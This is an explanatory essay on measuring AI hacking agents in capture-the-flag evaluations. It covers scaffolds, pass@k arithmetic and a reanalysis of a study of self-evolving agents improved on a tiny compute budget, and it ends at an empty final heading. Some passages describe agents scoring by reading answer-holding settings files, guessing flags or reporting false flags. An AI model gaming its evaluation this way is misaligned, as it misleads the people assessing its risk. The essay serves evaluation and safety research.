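# Self-evolving agents in cyber evaluations: what their scores measure

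## What a cyber evaluation measures, and what changes when the agent can rewrite itself

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these tests in closed environments, mainly to judge how much a model would help an attacker, and partly to see what it could do for defenders. The system tested is usually an agent, which is a language model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step, often for dozens of steps without human help.

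Evaluators have mostly treated the agent as fixed during a test. But after a failed attempt, a self-evolving agent uses the record of that failure to change its own instructions, notes, tools or code, and in some designs the model itself, before trying again. Scores tend to rise when agents do this, but can do so for quite different reasons.

### One task, from prompt to flag

Many cyber evaluations borrow their tasks from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which human teams break into deliberately flawed programs to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions. One of them, MOTP (short for "multiple one-time password"), has all the usual parts.

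The agent has to attack a small website behind a login. It gets a short description of the task, which is to capture the flag at a given network address, and a copy of the site's source files. Those files contain login details that anyone can read and a programming error in the check on one-time passwords. An agent that finds both weaknesses can get into the live site and retrieve the flag. The agent's copy of the files is identical to the live site's except that it contains a dummy flag, so the agent can't find the real one by searching its local files.

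The agent works inside a container (an isolated software environment) running Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in security tools. In each round, the model writes a response containing a command, the container runs the command, and the output goes into the agent's memory, which the model reads before it responds again. In this case, the memory held only the opening prompt and the last three rounds. A run ended when the agent submitted an answer or used up its 15 rounds.

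The verifier is the automatic check that decides whether the agent succeeded. For MOTP, it compares strings and returns 1 for the real flag and 0 for anything else. An agent that found only one of the two weaknesses gets 0, the same as an agent that found neither, although *Cybench* also offers a guided mode with intermediate questions and partial credit. The check has to be external to the agent because agents are unreliable judges of their own success. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source systems for automated penetration testing (authorised mock attacks). Eight of them reported a false flag on at least one challenge, for instance by mistaking an encoded string for the real flag. Using stronger models in the same systems did not eliminate the problem.

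An attempt is one run of an agent on one target, from a fresh start until the agent succeeds or its budget runs out. Other papers use the terms "trial", "rollout" or "episode".

### Model, scaffold and budget

It is tempting to read the resulting score as a property of the model. But everything around the model helped to produce it: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the code that decides what happens after each round. Together these make up the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, is explicit that an evaluation of an "agent" tests scaffold and model working together. (The guide also uses the word "harness" for the scaffold, as many papers do. An "evaluation harness" is something else, namely the software that runs the tests and records the grades.)

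The scaffold's effect is easiest to see when the model stays the same. Peng and colleagues ran all 13 systems on the same model under the same conditions. When they removed the knowledge base from one system, Cruiser, its score rose from 42 to 57, because the knowledge base had been retrieving material that did not fit the target and misled the agent. A scaffold's effect also varies between models, so it can't be subtracted as a constant. Zhang and colleagues gave two 2024 models a fuller terminal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven solved tasks to eight out of 40, and GPT-4o went from seven to four. Sonnet's gain of one task could easily be luck, but the results don't support the idea that better tools help every model.

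The remaining component is the budget, which sets how many rounds, submissions and attempts the evaluator allows, and how much text. Evaluators can choose different limits even when they use the same well-known benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran a 39-task version of *Cybench* with a Python tool alongside the command line, and allowed three submissions per challenge, whereas the original setup ended the run at the first answer. Two Cybench scores for the same model can therefore come from rather different tests.

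### Four places where change can occur

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model, a memory and a scaffold running inside two nested loops. The inner loop runs up to N rounds within one attempt. The outer loop runs up to k attempts, each starting with an empty memory. This description makes it fairly easy to locate a change and see what persists after it.

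Some change happens inside a single attempt. An agent that reads the login details in round four can use them in round five, drop a plan that failed, or write itself a small script. This is in-episode adaptation, and every working agent does it. When the attempt ends, the agent loses its memory and the evaluator resets the environment, so nothing carries over to the next attempt.

A self-evolving agent carries something across the reset between attempts on the same target. In the version that Wei and colleagues built, the model reads the transcript of the failed attempt and writes advice on what to stop doing and what to try, which goes into the opening prompt of the next attempt. Other designs could carry over a notes file or a finished tool. This is per-target adaptation. For MOTP, the advice might name the file with the login details, which would save the next attempt several rounds but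 be of no use against any other website.

A loop can also run across a set of training targets. A model proposes a new workflow for the agent (the order in which it plans, calls tools and checks its work), tries it on the whole set, and uses the success rate to propose another. The changed scaffold persists after the loop ends and can be used on targets outside the set. If the agent with this scaffold does better on those targets than the seed agent (the agent before any self-evolution), the change is a transferable improvement. To test this, the evaluator needs held-out tasks, which the loop never uses and which are kept for the final measurement.

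Finally, the change can be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The simplest method is to collect transcripts of successful attempts and train the model further on them. The change then stays with the model in any scaffold. It is also the hardest kind of change to inspect, because nobody can read the weights to see what the agent learned, as they could with a page of notes.

Actual systems mix these. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, observe that self-evolving systems usually improve their solutions to tasks while the scaffold stays fixed, and they propose changing solutions, scaffold and weights together. Changing all three may well make a stronger system, but it also makes a gain harder to attribute unless someone restores the original parts one at a time.

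Wei and colleagues draw a related distinction between deployment-time compute, which an attacker uses while working on the target, and adaptation-time compute, which the attacker uses beforehand to improve the agent. They expect deployment-time compute to improve skill at the current task, and adaptation-time compute to generally build broader skill that transfers to other tasks. This is a sensible default, but the timing of a change does not determine how widely it helps. A workflow tuned on fifty tasks from one competition can become too specific to the habits of the people who wrote them, while a note written after a single failure ("read the login code before sending any requests") might be good advice almost anywhere.

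Security work suits such loops unusually well, for three reasons Wei and colleagues give: success is usually unmistakable, an attacker can often copy the target and start over as many times as needed, and a working attack can be worth enough money to pay for all the failures. Copying the target does not always work. A live login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords keeps count of failed attempts, so an attacker may not be able to start over.

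### Counting attempts with pass@k

Language models vary from run to run, so one attempt says little about how often an agent would succeed. Evaluators therefore report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts does. The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. The evaluator runs n attempts on a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c successes. The estimate is the probability that k attempts picked at random from those n would include a success:

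pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k failed attempts. Take an agent that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 0.20. For k = 5, there are 252 possible picks and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Estimating pass@5 from the measured 0.20 as 1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ gives 0.67, but Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it is biased and on average comes out too low. Their own formula needs enough attempts to be useful. With n = 10 and c = 2, it returns exactly 1 for k = 9, because only eight attempts failed and any nine must include a success. They ran 200 samples per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

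The same agent can therefore score 20% or 78% without learning anything, depending on how its attempts are scored. The scoring method is not always obvious from a published score. *Beyond Success Rate* averages three runs per challenge, which estimates a per-run success rate. The comparison of terminals in *Cybench* takes the best of three attempts, which is pass@3.

A benchmark score is also an average over tasks, so two agents with the same score can differ in how much they gain from repeated attempts. Suppose one agent succeeds in 2 attempts out of 10 on every task, while another always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.20. With five attempts per task, the first agent's score rises to 0.78, while the second's stays at 0.20 however many attempts it gets. The second agent has reached a plateau, which matters for self-evolution because only a real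 change to the agent could raise its score.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is like letting an oracle who already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. This is somewhat unrealistic for everyday programming, where a user who wants one piece of code has no such oracle. But attackers can often tell which attempt worked, because it gets them in. Pass@k is therefore a more natural measure of hacking than of most coding, at least where the target allows repeated attempts.

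This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent draws from one unchanged agent. Chen and colleagues model the number of successes on a task as a binomial count, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of one coin. The assumption is less safe for agents than for plain code generation. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pass@k* that an agent's run leaves side effects in its environment, which the evaluator has to clear before the next run. If a half-finished script survives from attempt three, attempt four has a head start. If the agent rewrites its prompt after every failure, the later attempts come from a different agent and the formula no longer applies.

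### Four claims that a higher score might support

Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks, then 60% after a self-evolution loop. The simplest explanation is that it had more tries. If the unchanged seed agent had a pass@1 of 0.20 on every task, it would solve more than 60% of them given five attempts at each. To test this explanation, evaluators can give the seed agent as many attempts as the evolved agent used. Giving it the same total compute is better, because rewriting a prompt or scaffold also uses compute.

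If the evolved agent still scores higher, it may have adapted to this target. Its changes may encode where the weak file is and which approaches fail. It would probably succeed again in a frozen re-run, where it starts fresh on the same site and can't change any further. That is enough for an attacker who has one particular victim in mind and a copy of the victim's software to practise on, but it is little evidence that the agent would succeed against another victim.

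Most readers will want to claim that the agent has learned a method that carries over to new tasks, such as a better way of reading source code or a habit of checking a suspected flaw before building on it. Supporting that claim requires held-out tasks, and the results support it only for tasks that differ from those in the self-improvement loop about as much as the held-out tasks do.

Or the agent may have learned about the test itself, such as what the flags look like in this collection, that every target contains a flaw, or where the evaluator keeps the answers. Wei and colleagues report that each challenge in InterCode CTF, a set of tasks from a competition for high-school students, comes with a settings file that holds both the description and the correct flag. The test software reads that file to write the agent's opening prompt. An agent that found the file could score 1 without attacking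 the target. Held-out tasks give limited protection if they come from the same collection. They share its flag format, file layout and authors' habits, so knowledge of the test will carry over to them just as a sound method would.

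## Five ways to improve a hacking agent on eight GPU-hours

An attacker who downloads a model can use it differently from how its developer tested it. In a study released in May 2025 and published later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, Wei and colleagues examined how much an attacker with very little money and no outside help could improve an agent. They assumed a budget of eight GPU-hours (eight hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent), at an estimated cost of less than $36. Within that budget, the agent's success rate on a set of beginner-level hacking tasks rose by more than 40%.

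Other papers have cited the figure, including *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which uses it as evidence that static audits underestimate real-world risk. The figure fairly describes what the attacker gains, but it compares one attempt by the original agent with many attempts by the improved one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the agent changing itself. The counts in the paper's appendix partly answer that question.

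### The seed agent and its tasks

The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, which means anyone can download and alter its weights. Wei's team ran it in an existing scaffold, the NYU CTF agent, after removing the option to give up. Each attempt normally lasted up to 20 rounds.

That model is now outdated, and it was weak at hacking even then. In an average attempt it solved two or three of the 40 tasks in Cybench, and six or seven of the 200 in NYU CTF Bench, which come from a university's annual competition. It did far better on InterCode CTF, the high-school collection, and the experiments on self-improvement used those tasks. The absolute scores are therefore almost no guide to the agents of 2026. The comparisons remain more useful than the scores because they all start from the same model.

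Ten of the 100 InterCode tasks were unusable because seven relied on competition servers that had gone offline, two involved images that a text-only model can't read, and one lacked a file. The researchers split the other 90 into 54 development tasks, which the agent could learn from, and 36 test tasks. To make the two sets equally hard, they ran the seed agent ten times on every task, sorted the tasks into five bands by success rate, and drew both sets from every band. The seed agent had a pass@1 of 0.58 on the test tasks, or about 21 of the 36.

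### What the attacker could change

Running the same agent again from a fresh start uses the least compute of the five changes. Each extra attempt helps less than the last, because the tasks still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones.

An attacker can also allow more rounds within an attempt. Raising the limit helped up to 40 rounds but not beyond that. The agent often got stuck. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, it gave the same reply from the fifth round until the end. Longer attempts also produced more replies that the scaffold couldn't parse.

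Prompt rewriting is the only one of the five methods that adapts to each target. After each failure, the model adds advice to the next opening prompt, limited to one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The model must keep useful earlier advice, so the notes build up over repeated failures. This method changes only the task prompt and leaves the general instructions, tools and control code as they were.

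Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The researchers ran the seed agent once over the 54 development tasks, kept the 33 successful transcripts, and trained the model further on the 181 prompt-response pairs in them. Neither humans nor a stronger model supplied any solutions.

In the workflow search, the same model proposes the workflows. Each one is a new version of the function that runs each round of the agent, and its score on the development tasks guides the next proposal.

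### Paying before the attack or during it

More attempts, more rounds and prompt rewriting use deployment-time compute, while fine-tuning and workflow search use adaptation-time compute. The eight GPU-hours had to cover both kinds.

Which of these an attacker can use depends on whether the target can be reset. The paper calls an environment "non-stateful" if the attacker can return it to its starting point and "stateful" if earlier actions leave a lasting mark. An attacker can usually reset a downloaded program but not a company's live network, where a failed attempt may alert the security team or crash the service. Wei and colleagues therefore give the attacker one attempt in stateful environments and measure pass@1. In non-stateful ones, they count a task as solved if any attempt within the budget succeeds.

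| Change | When the attacker pays | Works without resets? | What eight GPU-hours bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During the attack | No | Up to 33 attempts per task |
| More rounds | During the attack | Yes | All the useful rounds (40), for 2.53 GPU-hours |
| Prompt rewriting | During the attack | No | At most 15 attempts per task |
| Fine-tuning | Before the attack | Yes | One training run, then up to 3 extra attempts |
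| Workflow search | Before the attack | Yes | About 3 new workflows, then up to 3 extra attempts |

The figure of about three workflows follows from the compute times in the paper. Generating and testing each workflow takes a little over two GPU-hours, and evaluating the winner takes 1.33.

The two-way split between environments oversimplifies real networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* adds defending agents that monitor the network, harden it and respond to intrusions during the attack. The target can therefore change even within a single attempt, and advice based on the last failure may be out of date.

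The budget also favours changes made during the attack because the compute used for preparation is spread over only 36 test tasks. Collecting the successes and fine-tuning on them took about six GPU-hours, or ten minutes per task. An attacker with 3,600 targets would need the same six hours, or six seconds per target, while the compute for repeated attempts would grow with every target added. The finding that preparation takes a lot of compute therefore holds for someone attacking a few dozen systems but may not hold for thousands.

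### One attempt against many

A 40% relative improvement on 0.58 gives a score of about 0.81, a gain of about 23 percentage points. The agent went from solving roughly 21 of 36 tasks to roughly 29.

The seed agent solves the baseline of 21 tasks in a single attempt, while the 29 tasks are solved by an agent that can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Some of that difference would appear even if the agent learned nothing, so the informative comparison is between prompt rewriting and plain repetition.

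The appendix has the numbers for it. It gives the average count of test tasks still unsolved after each of ten attempts, with and without rewriting. Subtracting from 36 gives the tasks solved:

| Attempts per task | Solved with prompt rewriting | Solved with plain repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 29.0 |

Ten plain attempts raise the score from 20.9 to 29.0, a gain of 39%, so an attacker can get nearly all of the headline improvement by rerunning the same agent unchanged. Rewriting scores higher from the second attempt on, but always by less than one task.

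The top row shows that this lead is weak evidence for rewriting. Nothing has been rewritten on the first attempt, so both columns describe the same agent, yet they differ by 1.1 tasks, which is more than the largest later gap between the two methods. Rewriting did start from the lower figure and finish higher, recovering 9.5 tasks against 8.1. But its lower start may reflect bad luck, and tasks that an agent fails through bad luck are the easiest to recover on a second try.

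Wei and colleagues report that rewriting reduced failures caused by unreadable output from 2.9 tasks to 0.2, and take this as a sign that the advice helped the agent follow the format. But these failures also fell under plain repetition, from 2.4 tasks to 0.1.

One of their published examples has a similar problem. The task was to decrypt a short file. After a failure, the model wrote advice to stop guessing keys by brute force, to build keys from common cryptographic terms, and to consider patterns often found in CTF challenges. An attempt with this advice succeeded, and the paper presents it as a case of the agent following its own instructions. But the agent decrypted the file with a simple rotation of the alphabet, which the advice never mentioned. It then submitted the flag with the wrong capitalisation and corrected it after the flag was rejected. A fresh attempt without the advice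 might well have succeeded too.

### The same comparison at equal compute

The comparison so far has held the number of attempts equal, which favors rewriting because an attempt with rewriting uses more GPU time. Eight GPU-hours allow at most 15 attempts with rewriting and up to 33 without. Wei and colleagues conclude from their compute curves that rewriting is still the most effective of the five changes at this budget, and they call it the one with the highest risk potential.

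Their own counts make that ranking look fragile. They note that success under repeated sampling often follows a curve of this form, with a and b positive:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b))

Fitting the curve to the plain-repetition results at one and ten attempts gives a ≈ 0.54 and b ≈ 0.40. The fitted curve predicts 27.1 tasks at five attempts, matching the table, and about 31.5 at 33 attempts. Rewriting was adding about a quarter of a task per attempt by the end of its ten attempts. At that pace, it would reach between 30 and 31 tasks at 15 attempts. These are extrapolations, and plain repetition could level off sooner than the curve predicts, but they suggest a near tie, with plain repetition perhaps slightly ahead.

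Researchers outside security have found the same weakness in comparisons of this kind. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times. This takes seven model calls instead of one, and extra computation is known to help by itself. The paper compared two such methods with independent sampling, using the same number of tokens, and both did worse. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the sampling baseline chose its answer by majority vote. A hacking agent has a verifier, so it needs only one correct attempt, which makes repeated sampling an even stronger baseline.

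Reflection can also help on early attempts and then lose its advantage. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents five attempts at questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. Agents that saw their notes on earlier failures led by one or two percentage points on attempts two to four, but by the fifth, agents without memory were ahead, 50% to 49%. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, agents outperformed those without memory when they saw their notes on only about three attempts in four. Notes can help an agent drop a bad idea, but evidently they can also keep it from doing so.

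That fits the theory in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), where refinement beats fresh sampling only if the failed attempts carry information about where they went wrong. The model's diagnosis can be unreliable at first, as long as it becomes reliable after the model has seen the same failure several times. In a CTF, the verifier reports only that a flag is wrong, so the model has to work out the cause from the transcript. Qwen2.5 may have been too weak to do that. *DENSE* (2026) compared ordinary self-reflection with a more structured digest of the earlier attempt, using the hard tasks of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line problems. After three rounds of feedback, the structured version was ahead by 3 to 10 percentage points on four newer models. How the agent learns from a failure therefore matters on those tasks, although the comparison did not include plain repetition.

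### Why rewritten attempts need a different measure

The usual pass@k formula does not fit attempts with rewritten prompts, because those attempts are not independent. The fifth prompt depends on how the first four attempts failed, and if the agent solves the task on the second attempt, there is no fifth. One misleading note can also spoil every later attempt, so failures come in runs.

Wei and colleagues recognise this, so for prompt rewriting they instead measure the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in its first k attempts, kept in their original order. They still call this pass@k, "with a slight abuse of terminology". *DENSE* uses a similar measure under a clearer name, cumulative pass rate. To learn how much such a measure varies, an evaluator has to rerun the whole chain from the first attempt, because shuffling the attempts within one chain would not show this.

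The researchers' plain-repetition counts may also be slightly too low. They computed them by drawing random sets from the attempts they had run. If they drew with replacement, as they did for their confidence intervals, some sets of ten contained the same attempt twice. Ten distinct attempts would then have solved slightly more, which would further narrow rewriting's lead.

The researchers compute the confidence intervals by resampling attempts but not tasks. They reason that the mix of difficulty is the same in every experiment, so it can't explain a difference between methods. That is reasonable for comparing methods on these 36 tasks, but the intervals then show only how much the score would vary if the agent tried the same tasks again, not how much it would vary on another 36 tasks of the same kind. With so few tasks, this second source of uncertainty is large. For a score of 0.81, a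 rough 95% interval extends about 13 percentage points either way if each task is treated as either solved or unsolved. The interval for a difference between two methods would be narrower, because both face the same tasks, but it would still include zero if the lead were less than one task.

The researchers also did not report re-running the rewritten prompts without further changes. A task that the agent solved on its seventh attempt counts as solved, whether the seventh prompt would work nine times in ten or succeeded only by chance.

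### Training on 33 successes

The changes made before the attack offer better evidence of learning, because the agent already has its improvements when it first sees the 36 test tasks. After five passes (epochs) through the 33 transcripts, the fine-tuned model beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts plotted. The researchers call this in-domain generalisation, and "in-domain" is an important limit because both sets of tasks come from the same high-school competition. But the appendix lists an average of 16.2 unsolved test tasks per attempt before training and 16.8 after five epochs, which would be no improvement.

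Training for ten epochs raised pass@1 on the development tasks but lowered pass@k at larger k on both the development and test tasks. Training on its own successes had made the model more likely to repeat approaches that had worked and less likely to try others. The number of tasks that ended with the agent stuck repeating one response doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8.

Training can raise an agent's pass@1 while lowering its pass@10. Suppose an agent solves each of two tasks 30% of the time, so its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@10 is 0.97. After training, it solves one task 70% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 0.35, but its pass@10 falls to 0.50. The trained agent is more useful to an attacker who has one chance at a live system, but less useful to one who can practise on a copy. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes pass@1 as a proxy for the reliability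 of a model's dominant path, and pass@k at large k as the boundary of what the model can find by exploring.

Later projects trained on far more than 33 transcripts. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used 486 successful transcripts to train three newer Qwen models, and *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used 9,464 synthetic ones, made without running any real challenge. The CTF-Dojo training raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points, but its transcripts came from stronger models, so the result shows what an agent can learn from those models rather than from its own attempts.

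All such training uses the flag to decide which transcripts are good. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects that the flag confirms the outcome but not how the agent reached it. If an agent guessed the flag or found it in a settings file, the transcript still goes into the training set, and the next model learns to do the same. A set of 33 transcripts is at least small enough for a person to read in full.

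It is also unclear how much stronger models can still be improved. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to make an open-weight model as dangerous as possible, using training on CTF tasks, a web browser and several ways of choosing among multiple attempts. Cyber performance barely improved. The paper's explanation is that the model had already been trained extensively as a general agent, so specialised training had little to add. The browser helped the agent make progress only 4% of the time. However, *Feyospace-v1* (2026) finds that CTF scores are highly sensitive to the training recipe, even among models from the same family. The two results are compatible if a good recipe is hard to find, in which case one failed attempt to improve a model is weak evidence that nobody else could.

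### A better workflow, and what it fixed

Workflow search produced the largest single-attempt gain in the appendix's failure counts. The average number of unsolved test tasks fell from 16.2 to 13.2 after two iterations, so a single attempt solved about three more of the 36 tasks. The average was 13.4 after nine iterations, so the later iterations brought no further gain. Wei and colleagues note that the process is noisy, since the designer model had only an average score to guide it.

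Most of the gain seems to come from fixing one defect in the scaffold. In the seed agent, 2.9 tasks per attempt failed because the scaffold couldn't read the format of the model's replies. With the new workflows, none failed for this reason. The improvement would carry over to any target, but it comes more from fixing the old scaffold than from greater skill at hacking, and a scaffold without the defect would have had less to gain.

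The designer's instructions allowed a workflow to request several replies from the model in the same round, compare them and keep the best. All of that sampling counts as one attempt in the score, so workflows given the same number of attempts could use different amounts of compute. This is a smaller-scale version of the problem with the headline.

### Measuring what an adversary could reach

None of this refutes the paper's main argument about what a risk assessment should measure. A developer who tests a model once, in one scaffold, learns how it performs in that setup, but an attacker can choose another scaffold and keep adjusting it. Wei and colleagues conclude that an assessment should state a budget and measure the best an adversary could do within it. At a minimum, they want evaluators to raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has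 stopped.

For this purpose, it doesn't much matter whether the extra eight tasks came from learning or luck, because the attacker gets into eight more systems either way. Repetition did nearly as well as rewriting, which arguably strengthens the case, since repetition takes no skill.

In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a blog post about the study, Wei extends the argument to law. Negligence in US tort law depends partly on whether a harm was foreseeable, and a harmful modification that costs $36 is easier to foresee than one that costs millions. He also cites SB-1047, a vetoed California bill that would have placed models fine-tuned below certain compute thresholds under the same oversight as the original models. Under rules like that, a developer would need to know what others could cheaply turn its model into.

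Reachable capability and ordinary performance are different quantities, but they are easy to confuse when both are reported as a percentage of tasks solved. Ordinary performance is what to expect from one attempt under fixed conditions. It is the right figure for comparing two models, or for estimating the danger to a live network where the attacker gets one chance. Reachable capability is the best result across many strategies, and it rises with the budget even if the model stays the same. If one laboratory reports pass@1 and another reports the best result from 33 attempts, the difference between their scores does not show which model is more dangerous.

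For each of the five changes, the paper reports the setting that performed best on the test tasks within the budget. This also tends to overstate what a real attacker would achieve, because they would have to pick a setting without seeing those results and would sometimes pick a worse one.

A budget of eight GPU-hours reasonably represents an attacker with almost no money, but a criminal group could spend a thousand times as much. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing the attacker before choosing the budget. An evaluation that models an unskilled attacker might use only simple prompts, while one that models an expert could include fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and a better scaffold. Evaluators would decide in advance how much effort to use for each type of attacker and publish that decision, which would stop them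 from choosing a budget after seeing which one gives a reassuring result.

When an agent has a generous budget, its failures are easier to interpret than its successes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that when a test gives the model strong guidance, failure is informative but success is only a weak signal of risk. The same reasoning applies to 33 attempts at a target that resets every time. If the agent fails all of them, it is probably no threat to that kind of target at that budget. A single success shows that the attack is possible for someone who can practise on a copy, but the agent's chance of succeeding on its first try against a live system could still be small.

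## How far a larger budget alone raises the score

For Qwen2.5, plain repetition raised the score nearly as much as prompt rewriting did. Stronger models may behave differently. Evaluators can test this by giving the seed agent more tokens, steps or attempts without changing its scaffold or weights. This test is the control for any self-evolution experiment.

On hacking tasks, a control agent that gets only a larger budget has become hard to beat, because current models keep solving more tasks at budgets that would not have helped earlier models.

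### Scores as curves

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The team works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. It ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside security, and added AISI's existing data from two cyber tests. Those data include results for ten models on a suite of 71 CTF tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

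The scaffold was a plain loop in which the model reasoned, acted and read the result. Three features let it use a large budget: a high token limit, compaction, and up to 999 answer submissions per attempt. In compaction, the model replaced the older part of the agent's history with its own summary once the history passed 130,000 tokens. In half of the attempts, the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the system had saved the answer. The cyber tests used a very similar setup, but there the agents always learned whether they had succeeded.

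The budgets allow less work than their size suggests, because they count every token the model reads, and it rereads its history at every step. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps used about 16 million tokens, an average of about 64,000 per step.

McFadyen and colleagues then plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded by the time the agent had used t tokens. If attempt i ends with score s_i (1 or 0 on most benchmarks) and first reaches it after κ_i tokens, then over N attempts

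score(t) = (1/N) · Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

where the last factor is 1 if the attempt got there within t tokens and 0 otherwise. One set of long attempts therefore gives the score at every smaller budget too.

| Benchmark | Usual published budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Where the curves level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Within the usual budget, for all six models |
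| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Mostly between the usual budget and the cap |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Earliest for the two oldest models; later ones mostly still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | No clear pattern |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models still rising |
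| AISI's CTF tasks | 2.5–50 million, in AISI's own tests | 50 million | Not calculated | All ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones | 10–100 million, in AISI's own tests | 100 million | Not calculated | Three of five models still rising |

The gains in coding are small partly because of the budget they are measured from. When a benchmark has a range of usual budgets, the study measures the gain from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

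A curve can also count as "still rising" after a small gain. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve level if the gain over the last doubling of the budget, converted to a rate per tenfold increase, is below one percentage point, which means the doubling added less than about 0.3 points. Each model makes 355 attempts at the CTF tasks (five at each of 71 tasks), so the curve counts as rising if two of them succeed for the first time between 25 and 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a single extra step in one of five attempts is enough.

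There is better evidence that the late gains on hacking tasks are worthwhile. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports private tests that AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran at 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

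Until November 2025, according to AISI, many models levelled off early because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Qwen2.5 fits that description. The 2025 advice to raise the budget until the score stops rising was easy to follow with such a model. It is much harder to follow when each further gain of the same size requires a budget increase twice as large as the one before.

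For that reason, AISI and Irregular also look at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed, and it eventually rises again at large budgets because the extra money goes to attempts that can no longer succeed. The measure suits self-evolving agents because the total can include the cost of rewriting the scaffold.

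### More tasks, or the same tasks more often

An average score can rise because the agent solves new tasks or because it solves the old ones more reliably. To separate the two, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent attempts solve it, so one lucky success is not enough. Reliability is the share of attempts on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens used per success.

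All three measures improved on the CTF tasks in a regression that compares models by release date, from OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a year later. Over that year, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points. Reliability on reachable tasks rose by about 22 points, and a success took roughly a quarter as many output tokens. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

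Newer models also gain more from a large budget, so the choice of token limit affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours.

The lower limit is still useful for tracking a trend. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI keeps to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the task length becomes impossible to estimate. But a low fixed budget would be a poor control for a self-evolving agent that had used 20 times as many tokens.

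An evaluator must also decide whether to give the seed agent its extra compute in one long attempt or in many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by splitting the same total across ten attempts and measuring pass@10. On TerminalBench, the closest of their five benchmarks to hacking, splitting raised average success from 65.7% to 72.0%. But the ten attempts overtook the single one only once the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, because below that each attempt was too short to make much progress. For Claude Opus 4.6, the single long attempt was still better at the cap. The researchers did not split the cyber runs this way, so it is unclear which control is best for hacking tasks, and an evaluator would do well to run both.

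### Cutting a finished run short

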